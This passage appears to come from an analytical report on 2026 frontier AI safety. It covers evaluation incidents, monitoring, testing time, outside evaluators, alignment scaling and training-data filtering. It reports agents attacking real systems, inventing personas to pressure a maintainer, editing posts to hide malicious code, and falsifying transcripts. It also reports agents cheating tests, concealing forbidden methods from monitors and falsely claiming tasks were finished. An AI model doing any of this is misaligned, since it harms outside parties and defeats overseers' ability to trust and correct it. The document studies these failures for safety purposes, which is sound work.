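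The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is serious because most alignment assessments depend on reading transcripts, which testers usually assume are accurate.

METR's investigation also had limits. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR also discloses that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting.

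### Anthropic's search for similar cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30 and later found a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, which told Claude it had no internet access when it did.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems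 installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across another set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed, and these contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

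Even the 9.2 million were far too many for people to read. The second search found the four known cases again, which is fairly good evidence that no similar case remains. But four is a small number for judging a search, and Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The first stage would also have excluded any incident that left no obvious sign of internet access.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

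### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, one old and one new, by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

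It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst of them, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says several attempts came close and that only people's vigilance stopped them.

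AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. It also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It had some reason to do so by July 21, four days before the first of these actions, when it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations.

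### Misconfigured environment or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude's written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so the company inferred that Claude had attacked real targets by mistake. Some outsiders still favor this kind of explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause was not a model deciding to break out, and Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argues that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves, but testers can easily set them up to attack.

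This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents best, because the testers had given Claude false information about where it was. It fits AISI's less well, because AISI had left the connection open on purpose. An error in some of AISI's prompts led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. At OpenAI, the agents broke through a barrier, and METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

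The environment also can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same test. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. Skill may explain part of this gap, since a weaker model might never get far enough to try. The nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions also aren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

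The best evidence about the models comes from experiments that varied the information they were given. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it did so less often when that would have meant giving up the task.

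Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in the models and to biased reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

AISI tested its own incident in a similar way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

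Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead with attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. For three of the six, this inconsistency was clear only with some wordings of the question. Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons than any other model for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

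A reasonable objection to these experiments is that they were simulations, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was right and its attack hurt nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the work because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. Mythos 5 had done this in both incidents, so saying it in a simulation does little to excuse its attacks there.

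Both the environments and the models were at fault. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the exercises as intended. A tester can repair an environment in weeks, but a model's tendency to explain away evidence remains after the test. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the filters are on. However, the security expert Bruce Schneier said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that "genie-like behavior", in which an agent grants a wish in a way its user didn't expect, was becoming more common. Press reports include an anecdote from ordinary use, in which an agent in Australia was asked to book a gym class and hacked the gym's system to take another person's place.

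XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI also differ over why newer models do better. In Anthropic's replica of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it, and the company thinks this may account for some of the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the later Opus 5.5, but suspect that it did better partly because it more often recognised an alignment test. Both explanations could be true, and neither set of results shows how much each contributed. Not every new model is an improvement, however. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks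 in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI could resume most of its evaluations after tightening its controls on internet access, introducing live monitoring of tests, and reassessing how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default. AISI also committed to checking that each task can be solved in the intended way.

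OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its plan includes stricter limits on network access across its research systems, regular automated attempts to break its own defences, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents. Anthropic has hardened its training and testing environments and set conditions that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without filters. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, a situation it had never tested before.

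Monitoring a hacking test is harder than monitoring ordinary use. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, but testers switch such filters off because they would also block the test. A monitor for these tests has to allow an attack on the practice target and stop the same attack on an outside system, a distinction the models themselves got wrong. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

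A barrier that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation avoids this problem, and AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Such barriers make tests somewhat less realistic, since a model cut off from the internet can't show everything it would do with access. The same barriers have to cover training. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and OpenAI's agents were already probing the package service during training two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

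## Time, staff and competition

Every check described so far has to happen after a model is good enough to be worth checking and before its developer wants to use it. Competition largely determines how soon the developer wants to use it. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new models from Google DeepMind in seven weeks. Companies work on several models at once, so each model probably got more testing time than the gaps between releases suggest, but the same specialists may have to assess them all.

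More computers help with some of the work, because a developer can run thousands of short tests at once. They don't help much with a task that takes an agent three days, or with retraining, which has to finish before anyone can test the result. A company with five weeks could correct a flaw and retrain about twice at the pace of the K2 Team's 13.3-day post-training, with just over a week left for all the testing. Human effort is even harder to scale. If an attribution graph takes a researcher three hours, five researchers working 40 hours each will finish about 65 in the week before a release.

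Companies rarely publish how long they tested a model. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. Anthropic's alignment review of Mythos Preview, which missed the most concerning behaviours, lasted 24 hours.

Rushing can reduce the number of tests and also make them less trustworthy. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 under time pressure to debug the model's own evaluations, and called this a structural problem. It warned that if schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

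A developer can't simply take longer over safety checks, because waiting can hurt it commercially. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

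### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators face the same deadlines and start with less information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR had one month to assess the risk from AI agents at all four companies. For a separate review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. This is far more than an ordinary customer sees, but evaluators who rely on asking questions can still miss problems they don't know to ask about.

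An evaluator inside the company can look for problems directly and follow a model through training instead of waiting for a finished one. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this arrangement and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He wanted the evaluators to examine both the models and how the company trains them.

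Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal tools at Anthropic, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can, however, require redactions. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

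In November, METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still can't do what Cotra had asked for, which is to reach their own conclusions from it.

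Some critics doubt that the arrangement is a check at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before it began that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion, which may embarrass Anthropic into acting, but unlike a bank supervisor, it has no legal powers and needs the company's permission to stay on site.

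Staffing may be the tighter limit. METR is on both companies' lists, and few organisations have people who can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in an audit's findings. It recommends the first as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Meeting these goals would require the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, and the paper warns that auditing could otherwise become a checkbox exercise.

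### Whether safety work outgrows capability

A testing window that is long enough today may be too short for a later model. How quickly this happens depends on how the amount of safety work grows as models become more capable. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this separately for each type of risk, using the formula

B(N) = aN^α

N is the model's capability, approximated by something measurable such as its number of weights or its training compute. B is the work needed to bring one risk below a fixed limit using a particular method, such as the number of training examples needed to stop a model from agreeing with users' false claims. The constant a sets the initial amount of work, and the exponent α sets how fast it grows as N increases.

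Suppose the developer's total budget also grows in proportion to N, so that it equals cN. Safety work then takes up this share of it:

B(N) / cN = (a/c) N^(α − 1)

As models improve, the share shrinks if α is below 1 and grows until it exceeds the whole budget if α is above 1.

In the table's hypothetical example, safety work starts at 10% of the budget. In the last column, nine-tenths of that initial work concerns a risk with an exponent of 0.6, and the rest concerns one with an exponent of 1.3.

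| Capability, relative to today | Share of budget, α = 0.6 | Share of budget, α = 1.3 | Share of budget, both risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 40% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 79% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 158% | 16% |

With α = 0.6, a model 100 times as capable needs about 16 times as much safety work, which the developer can easily afford because its budget is also 100 times as large. With α = 1.3, the same model needs about 400 times as much work, and the developer can no longer afford the work once capability passes about 2,150 times today's level.

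In the last column, a developer that measured only the first two steps would see safety work take a smaller share of its resources and might conclude that the problem was going away on its own. But the harder risk grows throughout and eventually dominates. Canale proves that, for sums of this kind, the fastest-growing risk that developers correct determines the long-run outcome, and that estimates from small models understate how fast the total will grow.

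Canale's threshold of 1 assumes that the budget grows in proportion to N. If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold becomes β. This matters for testing because the time available doesn't grow with capability. A developer with ten times the money can buy ten times the computing power but still has the same number of days before release. For work that more machines or people can't speed up, β is close to zero, and any positive α is eventually too high.

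The measurements so far are mostly encouraging, because they show safety work growing more slowly than model size, N, which means an exponent below 1. Canale reanalysed public data on small text classifiers and found that the computing power needed to reduce successful attacks to below 10% grew as N^0.60. He then trained open Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models stated, though both kinds of work grew faster among the larger models. For correcting agreement with users' false claims it was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain for him to say whether the exponent was above or below 1.

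He also planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. He could remove it with 128 to 256 training examples when he knew the trigger. Real developers will often not know it, and when he trained without that knowledge, the backdoor survived in four of the five model sizes.

Canale does not say which case holds for current frontier models. His experiments covered only a few risks, and each exponent applies to a particular risk, method and test, so a better method could lower it. The formula also covers only the failures that developers find and correct. A company could spend a shrinking share of its budget on safety and meet all its targets while failures its tests miss become more common.

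### Whether AI can do the safety work

If people are the bottleneck, AI could do the work instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this at Anthropic on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and all five agents could see the results before trying again.

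The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the training closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model scored 0.40 before training and 0.85 after, it closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if any benchmark score fails to improve, so the agents could not succeed by raising one score and ignoring the rest. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

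The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. On average, the agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher was paid $150.

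The agents' advantage over people is smaller than Anthropic's headline figures suggest. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six people closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The low cost matters more in practice, since it would let a developer try hundreds of fixes between releases.

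In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This seems to be a large saving of time, though the 65% probably overstates how well the snapshot would behave outside the audit, because Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose its winning method.

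The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to a monitor. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to hide their use of a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating. The monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and relied on their tendency to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to get a high score could be much harder to catch.

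A more basic limitation is that the agents need something to measure. They can't work on a failure that nobody has discovered, or on one too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each attempt at a fix slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result better.

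An earlier study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and trying out ideas to designing good evaluations. Before a release, a developer needs those evaluations mainly to find out whether it has missed a flaw.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, explains why AI may be a poor judge of whether the next model is safe, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The overall safety assessment is an estimate based on all the evidence, and nobody can check it against a right answer, so an AI trained on human approval will learn to produce assessments that people find convincing. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents built from the same model may also share mistakes, so a hundred supporting studies could provide little more evidence than one.

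In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an error here could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake. Human researchers make similar mistakes, and the paper doesn't show how much worse AI would be. Still, they cite some worrying evidence from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

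Automation also speeds up capability research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Capability research suits automation because benchmarks usually show quickly whether a change worked, while researchers get no such feedback on the judgements that safety depends on. AI will probably make safety teams far more productive, but there is little reason to expect it to help them more than it helps the capability teams they have to keep up with.

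### Whether developers can slow down

A developer could give its safety teams more time by pausing training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to do this if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but the February 2026 version dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace of development and loses the ability to do safety research on leading models.

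In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, RogerDearnaley puts this argument in numbers. He supposes that things go well with a probability of about 80% if Anthropic develops the technology quickly and 60% if anyone else does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This follows if Anthropic's participation only changes who develops the technology first. But a strong competitor also makes the others hurry, which could lower both probabilities.

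Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues in his second essay on pacing that the benefits are greater, because a leading company can start a "race to the top" in which others copy its safety practices to attract employees and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also draws others into a race towards superintelligence, and that the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low. He adds that a company in second place can set an example too. Amodei concedes this but thinks it works less well.

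By September, Amodei was convinced that progress needed to slow. Since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, and development was moving much faster. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take control of computers across the whole internet. In the September essay, he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. With current models to study, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

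Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace by then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", with companies using the time to put serious controls in place.

The second essay, on November 30, announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from developing and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it limited internal use of one model while testing continued. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained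 frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait.

Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay for the industry because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and he expects it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks it will make up nearly all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results of the group's model:

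| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all the figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the two waiting periods also assume that the developer follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Still, it makes sense that a repeated wait would have more effect than a single delay. If a pretraining run is late, researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, whereas each waiting period stops them from using the best new model.

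The 2–3 days measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safety work gets done. In six weeks, more than 100 additional people could make real improvements to security and monitoring, which would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived only slightly later. The delay makes almost no difference to work that takes years, such as learning to verify a model's goals. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the United States isn't that far ahead of China, he thinks this would require an international agreement, and he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

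It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much Anthropic has given up. Another commenter on the forum post, Archimedes, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that somebody inside would probably expose such a deception. Embedded evaluators could provide a better answer, and Amodei had described them as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but this is some evidence against the idea that a listed company can't wait six weeks.

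It is weaker evidence about a delay long enough for a rival to take the lead. Amodei's plan depends on other companies and governments slowing down too, and he notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Until companies coordinate, each decides for itself how long to wait. Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

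## Building safety into training data and training procedure

A developer that can't get more time for its checks could try to train a model that needs less checking. If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, it can't explain this to a user who gets past the filters or to a thief who copies the weights. Safeguards added later don't give the same protection. Training a model to refuse, for example, leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a clever prompt or a little further training can bring it out. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford review many attempts to remove an ability from a finished model and conclude that this is extremely hard.

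Developers can instead change which documents a model learns from, which weights each document can alter, or which behaviour earns a reward.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked any knowledge of the biology most useful for making weapons. They tested for this knowledge with an existing set of questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods, whose answers are harmless but closely related to the dangerous material.

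The filter had two stages. In the first, a program passed any document containing fewer than two technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of documents passed at this stage, which took very little computation. A small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then scored the rest, and the filter removed those above a cutoff. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

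O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For the main filtered models, they removed every pretraining document that the word list caught, about 8.4% of the total. For one of these models, they used the classifier to keep more harmless documents in the final stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

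The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the weights. They trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still resisted the attack. Post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the strongest, "circuit breaking", scrambles the activations that a dangerous topic produces, but even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance. This is an advantage for models with published weights, because companies routinely fine-tune them for ordinary purposes.

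The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, though, and a well-funded group could afford far more if it had the text.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model if they can give it the missing information as text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. An agent with a search tool could find such abstracts itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the user could find them too, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for a model that only looks up facts, but it becomes less convincing as models get better at combining papers and explaining why an experiment failed. Circuit breaking blocked the use of supplied text, so it complements filtering. No defence the team tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

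Filtering also removes useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Developers may find this harder to accept as they run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computing power, models perform best when trained on unfiltered data. That work tested quality filters, and a safety filter that removes a small and distinct subject might reduce performance much less, but the result suggests that large models can learn something useful from documents that look worthless.

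#### Filtering words instead of documents

Filters can lose less useful text by removing only parts of documents. A news story about Syria may contain two sentences on a parasitic disease, and a filter that has to keep or delete the whole story will either leave those sentences in or discard the rest of the story with them. Leaving them in matters because models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

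The researchers therefore labelled individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. They first used a sparse autoencoder to find tokens that strongly activated several medical features, then used these labels to train a classifier that needed much less compute to label the whole collection. During pretraining, they either left the medical tokens visible but stopped the model from learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

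The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. When a placeholder replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

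A model ignorant of a subject might not recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model that had seen placeholders refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the task is easy after token filtering because the model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. As this explanation implies, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily permit one part of a removed subject and refuse another.

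Token filtering also withstood fine-tuning better than an established "unlearning" method, which trains a finished model to forget a subject. At the largest size, the attacker needed about 13 times as much medical text to restore the filtered model's performance. Filtering became more effective with scale by one measure, but as models grew, the text needed to undo any of these methods shrank relative to the computing power used for pretraining.

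#### What developers have disclosed

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers already do some basic filtering for safety. Outsiders can't tell how well it works. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, includes "safety filtering" in a list of techniques without describing it. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published by August 2025 and found no precise account of what any of them had removed, how much, or with what effect.

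Nobody appears to have published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at frontier scale. The largest K2 model has about 55 times as many weights as those in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on 27 times as much text. A model that size might infer a missing fact from the surrounding chemistry and biology when a smaller one could not. A developer would have to pay for a second pretraining run, or at least a large part of one, to test this.

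Even a perfect filter on training data would work much better against some dangers than others. Details about pathogens appear in specialised papers with a distinctive vocabulary, and most customers will never need them. Hacking draws on programming, knowledge of how computers work, and patience in looking for mistakes. A useful coding agent needs the same skills, and it learns them from an enormous number of ordinary documents and from reinforcement learning. A developer could remove every published account of a hack from the training data and still produce a model that can read a program and find its flaws.

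Filtering training data is even less effective against bad dispositions, such as the recklessness Mythos 5 showed in cybersecurity tests, because no set of documents contains a disposition the way a virology paper contains a fact.

### Adding better examples

Developers can try to influence a model's dispositions by adding text to the training data instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages so that a model learns about a subject together with the reasons for caution. In one version, a language model turns the page into a conversation between a parent and a middle schooler. They discuss all the original ideas, but the parent rephrases whatever is harmful and explains why it is sensitive. Each sentence must be safe even out of context.

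The argument for rewriting is that deletion can leave a model naive. Earlier studies found that models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond properly. Medical text gave a different result in Rathi and Radford's experiment, but they argue that toxicity is a special case because toxic remarks consist of ordinary words that the model has already learned elsewhere. Rewriting keeps the subject in the training data and changes what the model learns to say about it. It therefore can't make a model ignorant of the subject, which makes it a poor choice for a laboratory protocol that nobody should be able to extract. *Safety Pretraining* used models with fewer than two billion weights, so it provides no direct evidence about frontier models.

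*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests the idea that models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. Much of that writing describes machines that deceive or rebel. If a model learns to predict such text and is then told that it is an AI, it may behave like the AIs in the text, so writing about these dangers could help cause them.

To test this, the researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra synthetic documents about AI misbehaving made the models' behaviour worse. Extra documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

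The method is easy to adopt because a developer only has to mix synthetic documents into its existing data, with no new algorithm and no need to filter the rest for alignment. According to the paper, the effect on general abilities is marginal, and small adjustments should deal with it. Developers can also keep publishing and collecting pessimistic writing about AI, since they can outweigh it with other text.

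This is good evidence that text about AI affects how small models behave, and it fits with Anthropic's exercise in planting a hidden objective, which also began with invented documents. It is weaker evidence about how a frontier agent would behave, because models with 6.9 billion parameters can't carry out the long tasks on which Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks it could recognise as harmful. A model might likewise learn from a million reassuring documents what a good AI would choose, without learning to choose it under pressure to finish a task.

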